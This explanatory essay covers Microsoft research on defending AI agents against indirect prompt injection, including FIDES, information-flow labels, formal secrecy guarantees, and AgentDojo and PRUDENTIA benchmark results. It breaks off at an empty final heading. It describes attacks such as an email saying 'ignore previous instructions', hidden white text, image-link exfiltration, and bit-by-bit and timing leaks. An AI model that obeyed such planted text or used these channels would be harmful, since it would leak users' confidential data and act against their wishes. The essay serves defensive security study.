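# Manuel Costa on securing AI agents with system-level guarantees

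## Manuel Costa's position and the problem it addresses

Manuel Costa is a computer security researcher, vice president and Distinguished Engineer at Microsoft. He works on *Project Roma*, Microsoft's research project on the security of AI agents, which are language models that can act through other software, for instance by sending email or editing files. Costa and his co-authors argue that training the model and filtering what it reads cannot by themselves make agents safe enough for critical work. In their view, the software around the model must also enforce rules that hold even after an attacker has manipulated the model.

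### Agents and indirect prompt injection

A language model only outputs text. In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, which introduced their secure agent design FIDES, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) explain how a developer turns a model into an agent. The developer passes the model a description of the available tools along with the prompt. The model can then produce either a reply to the user or a tool call, which is a structured request to run one of those tools with particular arguments. The surrounding application decides whether to execute the call. If it does, it adds the result to the conversation history and passes the whole history back to the model. The cycle repeats until the model produces a final reply.

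The application feeds the history to the model as a single string, so the developer's instructions, the user's request and the text of a stranger's email all arrive through the same channel. A tool call has no effect until the application carries it out, so ordinary software can intervene before then.

Costa and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to summarise recent emails on the progress of Project X and send the summary to the user's manager. In one of the emails, an attacker has written that the reader should ignore previous instructions and send the top email in the mailbox to an outside address. The agent has to read the emails to do its job, so the attacker's text enters the agent's history, and the model may treat it as another instruction. If it does, the agent uses the user's permissions to leak a confidential message. This is called an indirect prompt injection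 because the attacker never talks to the agent and only plants text where the agent will find it.

Microsoft (2025), in a post on its own defences, notes that the planted text can be in a plain text file or in white letters on a white web page, and that images, audio and video can carry injections once models accept them as input. An attacker can steal data even if the agent has no email tool. An injection can get the model to output an image link whose address contains the stolen data, and the user's browser then sends the data to the attacker's server when it tries to load the image. Other attacks get the agent to send phishing links to the victim's colleagues from the victim's account, or to run commands on the victim's machine.

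### Probabilistic and deterministic defences

Microsoft calls a defence probabilistic if it makes an attack less likely to succeed but doesn't stop every instance of it. Examples include training a model to give less weight to instructions found in data, using a classifier to scan incoming text for injections, and Spotlighting, a Microsoft technique that marks or encodes outside text and tells the model in its system prompt not to obey anything inside the marks. All three depend on a model's judgement about language, which can be wrong.

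A deterministic defence guarantees that a particular attack fails, whatever the model outputs. When the security researcher Johann Rehberger reported a version of the image-link trick to Microsoft, the company blocked the route the data left by. An injection could still have changed the model's output, but it could no longer send the data out, which is the only harm the guarantee covers. Microsoft says that detecting injections deterministically remains "an open research challenge".

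Permissions are the most familiar deterministic control. The principle of least privilege holds that a component should have only the access its task requires. Microsoft's guidance for developers applies this to agents by recommending the minimum number of privileges, each lasting only as long as the agent needs it. The Project X case shows a limit of this approach. The agent must be able to read the mailbox and send email to do what the user asked, and the attacker wants those same two abilities. An administrator could let the agent email only the manager, but somebody would have to anticipate that restriction for each task.

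Information-flow control (IFC) governs what may happen to data after the agent has legitimately obtained it. The system labels each piece of data by how far it can be trusted and who may read it, carries those labels over to anything derived from the data, and checks them before each tool call. In the Project X case, the attacker's email would be labeled low-trust. While that email is in the model's context, the system would refuse any consequential action, meaning a tool call that could do harm if an attacker caused it, such as sending a message to an outside address. This simple rule would also obstruct the summary the user asked for, and much of the design work in FIDES goes into avoiding that.

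Costa and colleagues base their argument on information-flow control (IFC). Neither the FIDES paper nor the 2026 Microsoft post on the same line of work mentions least privilege by name. The closest defence to it in the FIDES paper is a rival called Tool Filter, which asks the language model at the outset to discard the tools that a task does not need. The paper classes Tool Filter as probabilistic because a model makes the selection. Least privilege and IFC are compatible, and a sensible deployment would use both, limiting what the agent can reach and controlling where the data goes.

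### From data-flow integrity to Project Roma

Costa came to agents late in a long career in systems security. Microsoft's list of his publications begins in 1996 and includes his October 2006 PhD thesis at the University of Cambridge. A conference paper from the following month bears closely on his present view. In *Securing software by enforcing data-flow integrity*, Castro, Costa and Harris (2006) started from the premise that programmers write most software in unsafe languages such as C and that it would therefore stay vulnerable for the foreseeable future. They tried to stop attackers from exploiting the flaws rather than find and repair them.

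Their worked example is a server that reads network packets into a buffer of 1,000 bytes until a variable called "authenticated" becomes true. An attacker who sends a longer packet can write past the end of the buffer, overwrite the variable and skip the authentication check. To prevent this, a compiler analysis first works out which instructions could legitimately have written each value that the program reads. For "authenticated" there are two. The compiler then adds code that records which instruction last wrote to each location in memory and checks that record against the permitted set at each read. After the overflow, the last instruction to write to "authenticated" is outside the set, so the program halts with an exception. The defence is designed for an attacker who can write anywhere in memory, so it also protects the record itself. It increased running time on processor-heavy benchmarks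 by between 44% and 103% on average, although a web server under test lost only 23% of its peak throughput.

FIDES clearly resembles the 2006 work. In both designs, the vulnerable component stays vulnerable, a mechanism outside its control tracks where data came from, and a fixed rule determines whether the data may have its effect. Costa has not claimed that FIDES derives from the 2006 work, and the FIDES paper does not cite it. Microsoft makes a broadly similar comparison, likening its defences for language models to the mitigations that keep memory bugs from becoming working exploits.

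The parallel also has limits. Castro and colleagues could derive their rules automatically because a compiler can read the intended flow of data from a C program's source code. An agent makes up its plan as it goes, so FIDES depends on trust labels and on policies that somebody has to choose for each tool. The 2006 system could miss attacks but never raised a false alarm. Castro and colleagues thought this very important because users are unlikely to adopt security software that breaks working systems. They listed false alarms among the weaknesses of dynamic taint analysis, the family of run-time tracking methods to which FIDES belongs. FIDES does sometimes block legitimate actions when no attack is under way, which is a serious obstacle to adoption by the standard Costa and his co-authors set in 2006.

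Between these two projects Costa worked on confidential computing, which lets customers run programs on a cloud provider's machines without trusting the provider. In ExecutiveBiz's *Microsoft Unveils New Cloud Security Tool; Manuel Costa Comments*, Costa, then a principal researcher at Microsoft Research Cambridge, said of one such system that the "cloud provider cannot see the data or the code" that customers use for their analysis. In *Confidential Computing*, a session at a Microsoft research summit, Costa, Russinovich and colleagues (2018) described the aim as preserving privacy even against malicious administrators and hackers who have broken into the host's operating system. Here again the designers assume that an attacker controls a large and complicated part of the system, and ask what they can still guarantee.

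Project Roma addresses the same question for agents. Microsoft says the project aims to provide a deterministic, system-level layer that gives agents strong guarantees of security and confidentiality "even when the models they use misbehave". Its team of eleven includes eight of the nine people who wrote the FIDES paper, among them Boris Köpf and Mark Russinovich, the chief technology officer of Microsoft's cloud business, Azure.

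It is difficult to establish how much of the position is Costa's own. He appears not to have given a talk or interview, or written a post, on agents by himself, so his view has to be inferred from joint texts. He is listed first on the FIDES paper, but the author list is almost alphabetical, so his place in it is weak evidence of who contributed what. Köpf (2025) presented the work in a September talk with the same title as the paper. The 2026 post names Köpf and Santiago Zanella-Béguelin as project leads and Costa as a contributor. Because Costa co-authored both papers and is on the Roma team, it is reasonable to attribute the shared argument to him, but not any particular phrase.

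### The argument

Costa and colleagues write that AI models behave "stochastically and in weakly specified ways". The same request can lead to different actions on different runs, and no specification determines what a model will do with every possible input, so an attacker can search for inputs that produce the wrong action. Microsoft's 2026 post *Information-flow control* turns this into a rule of thumb for designers: anything an agent can do at a user's request can also result from a model's mistake or an injected instruction. Letting an agent send email therefore gives some of that power to anyone whose text the agent reads.

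Training and filtering reduce the danger but, in the view of Costa and his co-authors, give no strong assurance. One reason is that researchers have repeatedly broken published defences of this type. Another is that an attacker can keep trying. Microsoft once ran a public contest in which more than 800 participants attacked a set of prompt injection defences, and the resulting dataset holds over 370,000 prompts. A filter that missed one attempt in a thousand would let about 370 of them through, and a single success may be all a thief needs. The number would be higher if the attackers learned from their failures.

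Developers usually cover the remaining risk by asking a person to approve the agent's actions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), which Costa co-wrote, gives the example of GitHub Copilot Chat in Visual Studio Code, which can read on its own but needs the user's approval for other tool calls. The paper argues that people who face many such prompts start to approve them without looking. This is plausible, but the two studies it cites concern general security fatigue and alerts in clinical software, so they support the claim about agents only by analogy. The FIDES paper adds that an attacker can also deceive the person who is approving. Even without fatigue, an agent that stops for permission at every step saves its user little work.

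The authors therefore conclude that critical applications, such as enterprise, banking and medical uses, require deterministic guarantees. The 2026 post likewise states that security "can't depend solely on probabilistic mitigations".

The last step is the most open to dispute, because it depends on how much risk is tolerable. A bank already tolerates some card fraud, which it manages with spending limits and refunds, and it might treat sufficiently rare injections the same way. Costa and colleagues could best answer that a measured failure rate describes past attacks, while the next attacker will choose one that wasn't measured. That answer is stronger when a single leak is irreversible, as with medical records or trade secrets, than when the bank can reverse the payment the next morning. The argument also shows only that guarantees would be valuable. Experiments are needed to show whether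 an agent can have them and remain useful.

### How strong the claim is

The 2026 post limits its claim with the word "solely". Kolluri and colleagues similarly write that in security-critical applications "entirely relying on probabilistic defenses is not an option", but they grant that such defences may make a successful attack less likely. Nothing in these texts advises developers to stop training models to resist injections or to remove their classifiers.

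The FIDES paper even allows a probabilistic component inside the deterministic one. It suggests that a system might promote a document from untrusted to trusted after a classifier finds no injection in it. The paper warns that this can dilute the guarantee. If the classifier missed an injection, the document containing it would then be fully trusted. Still, the suggestion shows that Costa and his colleagues are willing to trade some certainty for usefulness.

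Microsoft's company-wide policy is similar but differs in emphasis. The company prefers deterministic defences for their "hard guarantees", uses probabilistic ones where no deterministic method exists, and asks for the user's explicit consent where neither is sufficient. Costa and colleagues want to ask for consent less often, so that the system asks the user only about actions it cannot show to comply with policy.

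Kolluri and colleagues write that IFC can replace human approval as a protection against attackers, but that it does not catch hallucinations or misread requests. An agent that misunderstood the Project X emails and sent the manager a mistaken summary could pass every check.

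## What information-flow control can and cannot guarantee

Information-flow control labels data, keeps the labels attached as the data moves, and checks them before each tool call. None of these steps depends on the model's judgement, so fooling the model does not change any label.

### Labels and how they combine

In FIDES, tools label the results they return. In Costa and colleagues' examples, a web search returns public, untrusted data, and a corporate database search returns confidential but trusted data. The user's request and the developer's instructions count as trusted and public unless someone chooses another label. A label can cover a whole result or a single field, so an email might have a trusted timestamp and an untrusted body.

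The labels form a lattice, which means that they have an order, written ⊑, and that any two labels have a least upper bound, called their join and written ⊔. If x ⊑ y, data labelled x may flow to a place that accepts data labelled y. The simplest integrity lattice has two labels, T for trusted and U for untrusted, with T ⊑ U. Joining T with U gives U, so combining trusted data with any untrusted data gives an untrusted result.

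For confidentiality, a label can be the set of people who may read the data, and the join of two labels is then the intersection of their sets. If {A, B, C} may read one document and {B, C, D} may read another, only B and C may read a text that draws on both. A smaller set of readers is a higher label in this lattice because it restricts the data more. FIDES gives each piece of data two labels, one for trust and one for confidentiality.

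Nobody can reliably tell which sentence of a prompt influenced which part of a language model's output, so FIDES labels the whole output with the join of all the labels in the prompt. Costa and colleagues mention a more permissive method, which finds the messages that influenced a response and generates the response again from those messages alone. Their framework could accommodate this method, but FIDES doesn't use it.

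Microsoft, in its June 2026 post, gives an example with no attacker in it. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales. Another is from Marco, who is curious about the figures but isn't authorised to see them yet. Once the agent has read both emails, anything it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}

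and the system won't send it to Marco unless a person reviews it. If Priya had copied Marco in, the label would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out automatically.

Under this rule, the label depends on what the model has read, not on what it writes, so even a reply telling Marco only "see you on Tuesday" would have the label {Alex}. So would a reply to Priya, who wrote the confidential email.

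### The two basic policies

Costa and colleagues describe two fundamental policies. The trusted-action policy permits a consequential tool call only if the decision to make the call and all of its arguments are trusted. The permitted-readers policy applies to calls that send data out. If S is the set of people allowed to read the data and R is the set of people who can see the destination, the call may proceed only if everyone in R is also in S. In Alex's case, S is {Alex} and R is {Marco}, so the policy blocks the call.

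The permitted-readers policy limits the damage from prompt injection but does not stop it by itself. An attacker can't use the arguments of a tool call to send a secret to someone who isn't permitted to read it, but could still get the agent to delete files or send messages to people who are entitled to read them. The trusted-action policy stops the injected action itself, but it lets confidential data leave when the agent acts in a trusted context. Costa and colleagues accept this because they assume such a release is intentional. Security researchers call this robust declassification, which means that secrets may be released but an attacker can't trigger the release.

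A system can require both policies. It can also let either one suffice, which is what Kolluri and colleagues do for tools that send data out. The combinations give different results in three simple cases:

| Policy | Injected order to delete a file | Injected order to email a secret to the attacker | Model's own mistake, in a trusted context, that emails a secret to the wrong person |
|---|---|---|---|
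| Trusted action only | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Permitted readers only | Allows | Blocks | Blocks |
| Both required | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Either suffices | Not used for this tool | Blocks | Allows |

Microsoft's sample policy for sending chat messages permits any message composed in a trusted context, whoever the recipients are. If a company applied the same policy to email and labelled mail from colleagues as trusted, the agent in Alex's case could send Marco the sales figures without review. To prevent this, the company would have to treat the emails as untrusted or enforce the readers check in every context.

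### Keeping untrusted text away from the planner

The trusted-action policy makes a plain agent almost useless for many tasks. Once the agent reads one untrusted email, the label of its conversation history rises to U and stays there. Every later output of the model inherits that label, so the system refuses every consequential action for the rest of the task.

FIDES hides data in variables to keep it from raising the label of the history. When a tool returns a result, FIDES compares the result's label with the history's. If adding the result would raise the history's label, FIDES stores the fields that would raise it in memory, along with their labels, and shows the model variable names in their place. The model still sees the other fields. It can use a variable name as an argument in a later tool call, and the software substitutes the real content just before the call runs. The decision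 to make the call then remains trusted even though that argument is not.

This is enough if the user asks the agent to read the top three emails and forward them to a colleague as a Slack message. It isn't enough if the user wants a summary, because something has to read the emails. FIDES takes its solution from Willison (2023), in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Willison proposed a privileged model, which takes the user's commands and has access to tools, and a quarantined model, which reads untrusted content and has no tools. In FIDES the summary task has three steps:

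1. The planner reads three emails, whose contents go into a variable.
2. It asks the quarantined LLM to summarise that variable, and the summary goes into a second variable.
3. It sends the second variable to the colleague.

The planner never receives the text of the emails or the summary. It could have produced the whole plan before the agent read any emails. This is roughly what Costa and colleagues mean by a data-independent task, one that some fixed sequence of tool calls and a final response can complete whatever the data is.

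Data-dependent tasks are harder because the planner has to learn something from the data before it can choose its next action. Suppose the user asks the agent to check the top three emails for a meeting request and to create a calendar event if there is one. Inspecting the emails directly would bring any injection into the planner's history. FIDES can instead have the quarantined LLM return a Boolean (true or false) indicating whether there is a meeting request. Constrained decoding, which prevents a model from producing output outside a given format, ensures that the output is a Boolean. The planner inspects that single bit. If it is true, the planner has the quarantined LLM extract the event details into another variable and passes that variable to the calendar tool.

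This breaks the rule that only trusted data may influence an action, since the Boolean came from untrusted emails. Costa and colleagues extend their labels to record the data's type, ordered from Boolean at the bottom, through a choice from a fixed list, to free text at the top. A looser policy can then accept an untrusted Boolean where it would refuse an untrusted string. They argue that a Boolean on its own is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. An attacker can still choose whether the answer is true or false, and can write the event details, but can't use the answer to tell the planner to do something else.

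Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *The LLMbda Calculus*, object that this exception is hard to audit because, on a given run, an auditor can't tell whether a small value that the policy let through was harmless or a real leak. They also note that Costa and colleagues did not use the exception in their own experiments. The labels also don't record how many Boolean answers the planner has read, because the join of two Boolean labels is another Boolean label. Twenty such answers can distinguish about a million cases, so a policy meant to limit an attacker's influence would also have to count the questions.

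### What the formal guarantee says

Costa and colleagues show that their labelled agent loop can enforce a confidentiality property called explicit secrecy. Schoepe, Balliu and colleagues proposed this property in *Explicit Secrecy* because many taint-tracking tools were in use, but it was unclear what security policy they enforced.

The definition compares two versions of the data that the tools can read and write. Call them stores d₁ and d₂, and write d₁ ≈ d₂ if they agree on everything public, whatever their secrets. Such stores are "low-equivalent". Now run the agent on d₁ and let g be the combined effect on the store of the tool calls it makes. Explicit secrecy requires that, for every such d₁ and d₂,

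if d₁ ≈ d₂, then g(d₁) ≈ g(d₂).

Someone who can see only the public data should notice no difference if the agent's tool calls are replayed with different secrets. If the agent had copied a secret into a public message, that message would change and the test would fail.

The main weakness of explicit secrecy is that its definition keeps the sequence of calls fixed. Suppose an agent reads a confidential file that records whether a merger has been approved. If the merger has been approved, the agent calls a tool that takes no arguments and posts a fixed notice in a public channel. Otherwise, it does nothing. Anyone watching the channel learns whether the merger was approved. Yet replaying the call on a store with the opposite answer posts the same notice, so the agent satisfies explicit secrecy.

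Non-interference is a stronger property that would rule this out. It requires the public results to match when the agent runs afresh on each store and is free to choose different calls. Costa and colleagues reject it as too restrictive because, in their view, it would essentially stop an agent from calling any tool with public effects after one that may read secrets. An assistant that had opened a confidential document could no longer post to a public page, even about something unrelated. They point out that web browsers and TaintDroid, a privacy monitor for smartphones, also enforce only explicit secrecy.

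Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, agrees that non-interference is too strong for a useful agent. For example, an assistant that sends its owner's availability to anyone who requests a meeting discloses private data on purpose. Dongol instead compares an agent with a reference agent that has the same plan and checks but a model that never follows instructions in untrusted content. The agent is secure if an injection reveals only what the reference agent could also have been made to reveal.

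Dongol proves that an agent meets this standard if, when it first reads untrusted content, it permanently loses every tool an injection could call. Dongol equates this rule with FIDES's trusted-action policy, applied to the whole context, so the theorem gives the policy some independent support. But the theorem only covers agents that fix their plan before reading anything untrusted, which excludes agents whose model chooses every call, such as the FIDES planner.

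Garby and colleagues are less willing to give up non-interference. They designed a small programming language for agents and proved that every program in it satisfies a probabilistic form of the property, including agents that write and run their own code. Costa and colleagues' proof treats the model as a deterministic function, whereas real models usually sample their outputs. Garby and colleagues' language can also confine a secret to a separate branch of the conversation, so reading it doesn't have to restrict everything that follows. This work weakens the claim that non-interference is impractical but doesn't refute it. Some ordinary tasks, such as reading a file and acting on its contents, still need an explicit command to treat untrusted data as trusted, and the unconditional guarantee holds only for plans without that command.

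### Leaks and falsehoods that remain

Costa and colleagues acknowledge that an observer who sees the sequence of tool calls may infer "limited information" from it, but how limited is open to dispute. In one of Dongol's test cases, called Tagged Branch, an agent sends an attacker either 1 or 0 depending on the quarantined model's answer. Both numbers are public constants, so every message passes the check, but an injection can make the answer depend on the user's private notes. Garby and colleagues argue that such leaks can be made efficient. They describe one in CaMeL, a related design by Debenedetti and colleagues. An attempt succeeds or fails depending on a secret, and an outer loop retries it, which lets an attacker extract the whole secret one bit at a time.

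The FIDES model also excludes timing and the length of network packets. Dongol shows that timing can leak information even when a person approves the exact text of each outgoing reply. In the example, an injection makes the agent try to send a private value early. If the value equals the approved reply, the message goes out one step sooner, and an attacker who times the message learns that the two match. Visible refusals can leak information in a similar way, for example when an error message reveals whether a private setting permits some tool.

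Information-flow control also doesn't make the content of a message true. In the summary task, one of the three emails could contain an instruction for the quarantined LLM to write an empty or false summary, which the planner would still send to the colleague. Costa and colleagues note that a stricter policy could require trusted arguments as well, but then the agent could not send any summary of untrusted emails. They suggest that software could show readers the low-trust label on such text, or block the text.

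A false argument in a tool call can do more harm than a false summary. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues used a version of the trusted-action policy that checks the decision to call a tool but ignores the labels of its arguments. An agent under this policy that was told to pay an invoice could take the account number from an untrusted document, because the decision to pay came from the user. An attacker who altered the number would receive the money. Garby and colleagues encountered a related case in tests, where an agent had to pay whatever a text file instructed and the attacker replaced the file. They suggest that such cases mark the limit of information-flow defences, because the attack can be detected only from the meaning of the text.

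### What the guarantee takes for granted

Kolluri and colleagues write that the policies provably eliminate prompt injections if the data is labelled appropriately and the policies are specified correctly. Both conditions are hard to meet. FIDES infers who can read an email from its sender and recipients. If someone has since shared the email more widely, the label is too strict, which is safe. But it is unsafe to label untrusted text as trusted. If an employee pastes a stranger's text into a document that the system labels as trusted, the system will also trust any instructions in that text.

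The threat model also trusts the user, the language model, the developer's instructions and the tool descriptions. The attacker can alter the untrusted data that tools fetch and can see the effects of some tool calls, but can't read the agent's exchanges with the model. Kolluri and colleagues list what this leaves out:

- jailbreaks and direct prompt injections, in which the malicious text arrives through a trusted channel such as the user's own prompt
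- tool poisoning, in which an attacker hides instructions in a tool's description
- hallucinations and misread requests, which need no attacker at all

These exclusions follow from how the labels work. A label records where text came from, so it can't reveal that a trusted source is hostile or mistaken.

### Upgrading untrusted data

Costa and colleagues suggest that a classifier could promote documents from untrusted to trusted, but this would make the system's security probabilistic again. The theorem would remain valid, but its premise that the labels are correct would hold only most of the time. The classifier would be much safer as an additional filter that could reject a document but never raise its label, because the ordinary policy checks would still apply to any injection it missed.

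PRUDENTIA, the 2026 successor to FIDES, lets the user promote data instead. Kolluri and colleagues give the example of an email with ten to-do items, each needing a consequential action. The user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate calls, but any instruction the user overlooked in the email would then also run without further approval. They chose not to offer an equivalent shortcut for secrets, because whether private information should be released depends heavily on the situation.

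Endorsement can still weaken the protection of secrets. Kolluri and colleagues' policy for outgoing data lets an agent send data whenever the context is trusted. If a user endorses an email that contains an injection, the injected instruction could make the agent send a confidential file to an outsider, and the policy would allow it. Requiring both policies would prevent this. Garby and colleagues build a comparable separation into their language, so endorsing untrusted data leaves the confidentiality guarantee intact.

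### Trusting a model that may misbehave

The FIDES threat model counts the language model as trusted, while Microsoft promises that Project Roma will protect agents even when their models misbehave. These claims seem to contradict each other, partly because "trusted" has a narrow meaning in the threat model. Costa and colleagues assume that the attacker has not tampered with the model or its configuration, but they don't assume that the model makes good decisions. They say that models make mistakes even when all the data is trusted. If an untrusted email in the model's history causes it to misbehave, the checks hold however badly it behaves.

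The guarantee is weaker when the model makes a mistake without being misled. Suppose it misreads a request and decides to delete the user's mailbox before it has opened any email. Its context is still trusted, so the trusted-action policy permits the deletion. The permitted-readers policy is more robust because it checks only where data is going, so it applies equally to an attack, a mistake or a deliberately corrupted model. But it governs only the release of data, and a system that lets a trusted context override it loses even that protection. Project Roma's promise is therefore broader than the guarantee Costa and colleagues have established, which concerns models misled by data that the system has correctly labelled as untrusted.

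## Benchmark results for FIDES and PRUDENTIA

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates an office workspace, a travel service, a bank and a Slack workspace. Its 97 user tasks are ordinary requests, such as paying a bill or reserving a hotel. Its 36 injection tasks are attacker goals, such as getting the agent to invite someone new to the company's Slack. The researchers paired each user task with every injection task in the same setting and planted the attacker's text in data the agent might read. The text followed a standard template written with knowledge of the agent's tools. The benchmark's code then checked whether the agent had completed the user's task and whether it had completed the attacker's. The main tests used OpenAI's GPT-4o, and further tests of task completion used its reasoning model o1. The results are averages over five runs.

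### Successful attacks

The researchers also read through the attacks that AgentDojo had scored as successful and removed those they thought it had misjudged. These are the counts before and after that review:

| Agent | Scored by AgentDojo | After review |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | 160 | 152 |
| Tool Filter | 25 | 20 |
| FIDES without policy checks | 23 | 21 |
| Agent that can never open hidden data | 12 | 0 |
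| Basic agent with policy checks | 20 | 0 |
| FIDES with policy checks | 3 | 0 |

Tool Filter, the best probabilistic defence in the comparison, did about as well as FIDES with its checks turned off. FIDES hides untrusted text from the planner, but the planner can still open it, and then only the checks prevent it from following an injection. The security therefore comes from the checks, which worked equally well on the basic agent.

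Costa and colleagues appear to overstate the result when they write that almost all attacks succeeded against the basic agent. Each setting has at least 16 user tasks, so pairing them with the 36 injection tasks gives at least 576 combinations. The 152 successful attacks are at most about a quarter of these.

The zeros depend partly on what the reviewers counted as an attack. Some exclusions are uncontroversial, such as cases where AgentDojo counted an attack as successful because the agent requested a tool call, even though the policy then blocked it. Others are judgement calls. The reviewers excluded an injection that makes the agent tell the user a certain place is "incredibly gorgeous and worth a visit" because it neither changes the agent's actions nor leaks data, but the user might still book a trip on that advice.

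AgentDojo has no trust labels, so the researchers marked a data field as untrusted if any injection task in the benchmark used it. For instance, if one attack arrived in the body of an email, all email bodies became untrusted. This gave them a clear baseline, but it also meant that no attack in the test could arrive with a trusted label. The result shows that the software enforces its policies and that those policies cover AgentDojo's attacks. It provides little evidence of how well a company would label its own data without knowing where the next attack will appear.

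### The cost in completed tasks

Policy checks also block legitimate work. The following figures are unweighted means of the completion rates in the four settings, with no attack under way:

| Agent | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no checks | 84% | 84% |
| FIDES, no checks | 61% | 78% |
| Basic agent with checks | 42% | 44% |
| FIDES with checks | 50% | 61% |

The FIDES paper's summary of these results is easy to misread. It says that FIDES completes "8 % more tasks" than a basic planner, which is the percentage-point difference between 50% and 42% when both agents are under policy checks. Compared with the undefended agent, FIDES with GPT-4o loses 34 points. The paper also reports a loss of only 6.3% with the checks turned off, but that figure is for o1 (GPT-4o loses 23.7 points), and FIDES doesn't stop attacks without the checks. For someone deciding whether to adopt FIDES,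 the most relevant number is the loss for o1, the better model, with the checks on, which is about 23 points.

The effect on task completion varied by setting. With GPT-4o, the checks cut the basic agent's completion rate on Slack tasks from 93% to 20%, and FIDES raised it to 48%. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41%, compared with 73% for the basic agent with checks. Many travel tasks need only tools that the policy allows even after the agent has read untrusted data, so hiding the data did not help, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

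Some tasks fail because the policy blocks them as intended. Several banking tasks, for example, require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, which the policy forbids. Costa and colleagues classified about 20 of the 97 tasks as data-dependent. They expect a perfect model to complete all the others under their policies, which would give a mean completion rate of about 75%. FIDES with o1 comes close to the maximum possible in banking and Slack, but it completed only 64.5% of workspace tasks against a possible 95%. A better model could close much of that gap, but the policy would still block the same banking tasks.

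The gap in task completion between FIDES and the undefended GPT-4o agent narrows under attack. The undefended agent's mean completion rate fell from 84% to 72%, because injections diverted it from the user's task, while FIDES with checks stayed at about 50%.

### Measuring approvals

Kolluri and colleagues, including Costa, argued in 2026 that completion rates measure the downside of deterministic defences but not their main benefit. In practice, an undefended agent has to ask permission before consequential actions. Comparing its completion rate with that of a FIDES agent that gets no help therefore means comparing an agent with unlimited approvals to one with none.

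They proposed two measures. For each task i, let v(i) be the number of tool calls that the software can't show to comply with policy, each of which would need a person's approval. For a set of n tasks:

HITL load = the sum of v(i) over the tasks the agent completes

TCR@k = (number of tasks completed with v(i) ≤ k) / n

HITL stands for human in the loop and TCR for task completion rate. TCR@0 is the share of tasks the agent finishes with no approvals, and TCR@∞ is the ordinary completion rate, where the agent gets as many approvals as it needs. For a basic agent without information-flow control, every consequential call counts towards the HITL load.

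This is a fairer comparison, but HITL load leaves out failed tasks, so an agent can lower its load by completing fewer tasks. Kolluri and colleagues justify the omission by saying a user would notice the lack of progress and stop the agent. But in most failed runs, the agent kept attempting actions that the policy didn't allow, and a real user would see at least some of the resulting requests.

The measures also count all approvals equally. If the user separately approves each call for the email with ten to-do items, the task adds 10 to the HITL load and counts as complete only when k is at least 10. If the user endorses the email instead, the task adds 1.

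Suppose an attacker has added an eleventh item in white text, telling the agent to change the user's password. With separate approvals, the user would see a password change request unrelated to the list and could refuse it. With endorsement, the user has one chance to notice the hidden line, and if they miss it, the policy allows the password change. The HITL load is still 1. The measure rewards the agent for replacing ten narrow decisions with one broad decision that can be much harder to get right. A dialog that shows hidden text and its source would help, but Kolluri and colleagues leave its design to future work.

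Their experiments don't test this risk. They measured HITL load on runs without attacks and assumed that a person would approve every call in a successful run. For attacks, they assumed that a person would review and stop any harmful call. The results show how often an agent would need to ask for approval, but because no people took part, they don't show how well people would judge the requests. Nor do they show whether fewer requests would make people more careful, which is an important part of the case for reducing them.

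### PRUDENTIA on AgentDojo

In FIDES, the model isn't given the rules and may open an untrusted email unnecessarily, after which the software blocks the action it was about to take. PRUDENTIA enforces the rules in the same way, but it includes each tool's policy in the tool's description and shows the model the label of its own context. Before opening hidden data, the model is supposed to call a planning tool, stating why it needs the data and what actions it will take afterwards. It can then ask the user to endorse the data, or open it without asking and work under the restrictions.

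In one run, a user asked for a summary of the day's appointments and a link to reset a password. The agent reasoned that it only had to show the user information and would make no consequential calls afterward, so it opened the data without endorsement and finished the task with no approvals. Always asking for endorsement would have interrupted the user unnecessarily.

Kolluri and colleagues compared PRUDENTIA with FIDES and with a basic agent that asks permission for every consequential action:

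| Model | Agent | Completed with unlimited approvals | Completed with no approvals | HITL load |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Basic | 72.2% | 28.0% | 59.4 |
| | FIDES | 56.3% | 50.3% | 7.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 61.4% | 42.5% | 23.8 |
| o3-mini | Basic | 62.5% | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| | FIDES | 64.3% | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 69.8% | 59.1% | 16.4 |
| o4-mini | Basic | 70.1% | 32.8% | 48.6 |
| | FIDES | 75.7% | 53.2% | 36.8 |
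| | PRUDENTIA | 73.2% | 59.4% | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | Basic | 72.3% | 35.1% | 52.0 |
| | FIDES | 78.9% | 57.1% | 41.3 |
| | PRUDENTIA | 80.0% | 72.7% | 7.3 |

With o4-mini, PRUDENTIA completed slightly fewer tasks than FIDES but needed about half as many approvals. With o3-mini, the two needed a similar number of approvals, but the share of tasks completed without any rose from 50.1% with FIDES to 59.1% with PRUDENTIA.

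With GPT-5, PRUDENTIA completed 72.7% of tasks without any approvals, about the same as the basic agent with unlimited approvals. This is the best evidence in either paper that an agent can be secure without losing much usefulness. On this benchmark, the loss that looked so large in 2025 had almost disappeared. PRUDENTIA did better than FIDES with GPT-5 but worse with GPT-4o, where it needed three times as many approvals and completed fewer tasks without any. Telling a model about the rules seems to help only if the model is good enough at planning around them, which suggests that the design should improve as models do.

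The undefended GPT-4o agent completed about 84% of tasks in the 2025 paper and 72% in the 2026 paper, so it is safer to compare agents within each paper than across the two.

PRUDENTIA also costs more to run. With GPT-4o, it cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 US cents per task, depending on the setting, compared with 1.5 to 3.3 cents for FIDES and 0.4 to 1.1 cents for a basic agent with policy checks. With o4-mini on banking tasks, PRUDENTIA took about eight turns, while the basic agent with checks took fewer than three. Kolluri and colleagues had not tried to reduce these costs, and a few cents is little to pay for avoiding an interruption. The delay from the extra turns may matter more to a user waiting for an answer.

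### PRUDENTIA on WASP

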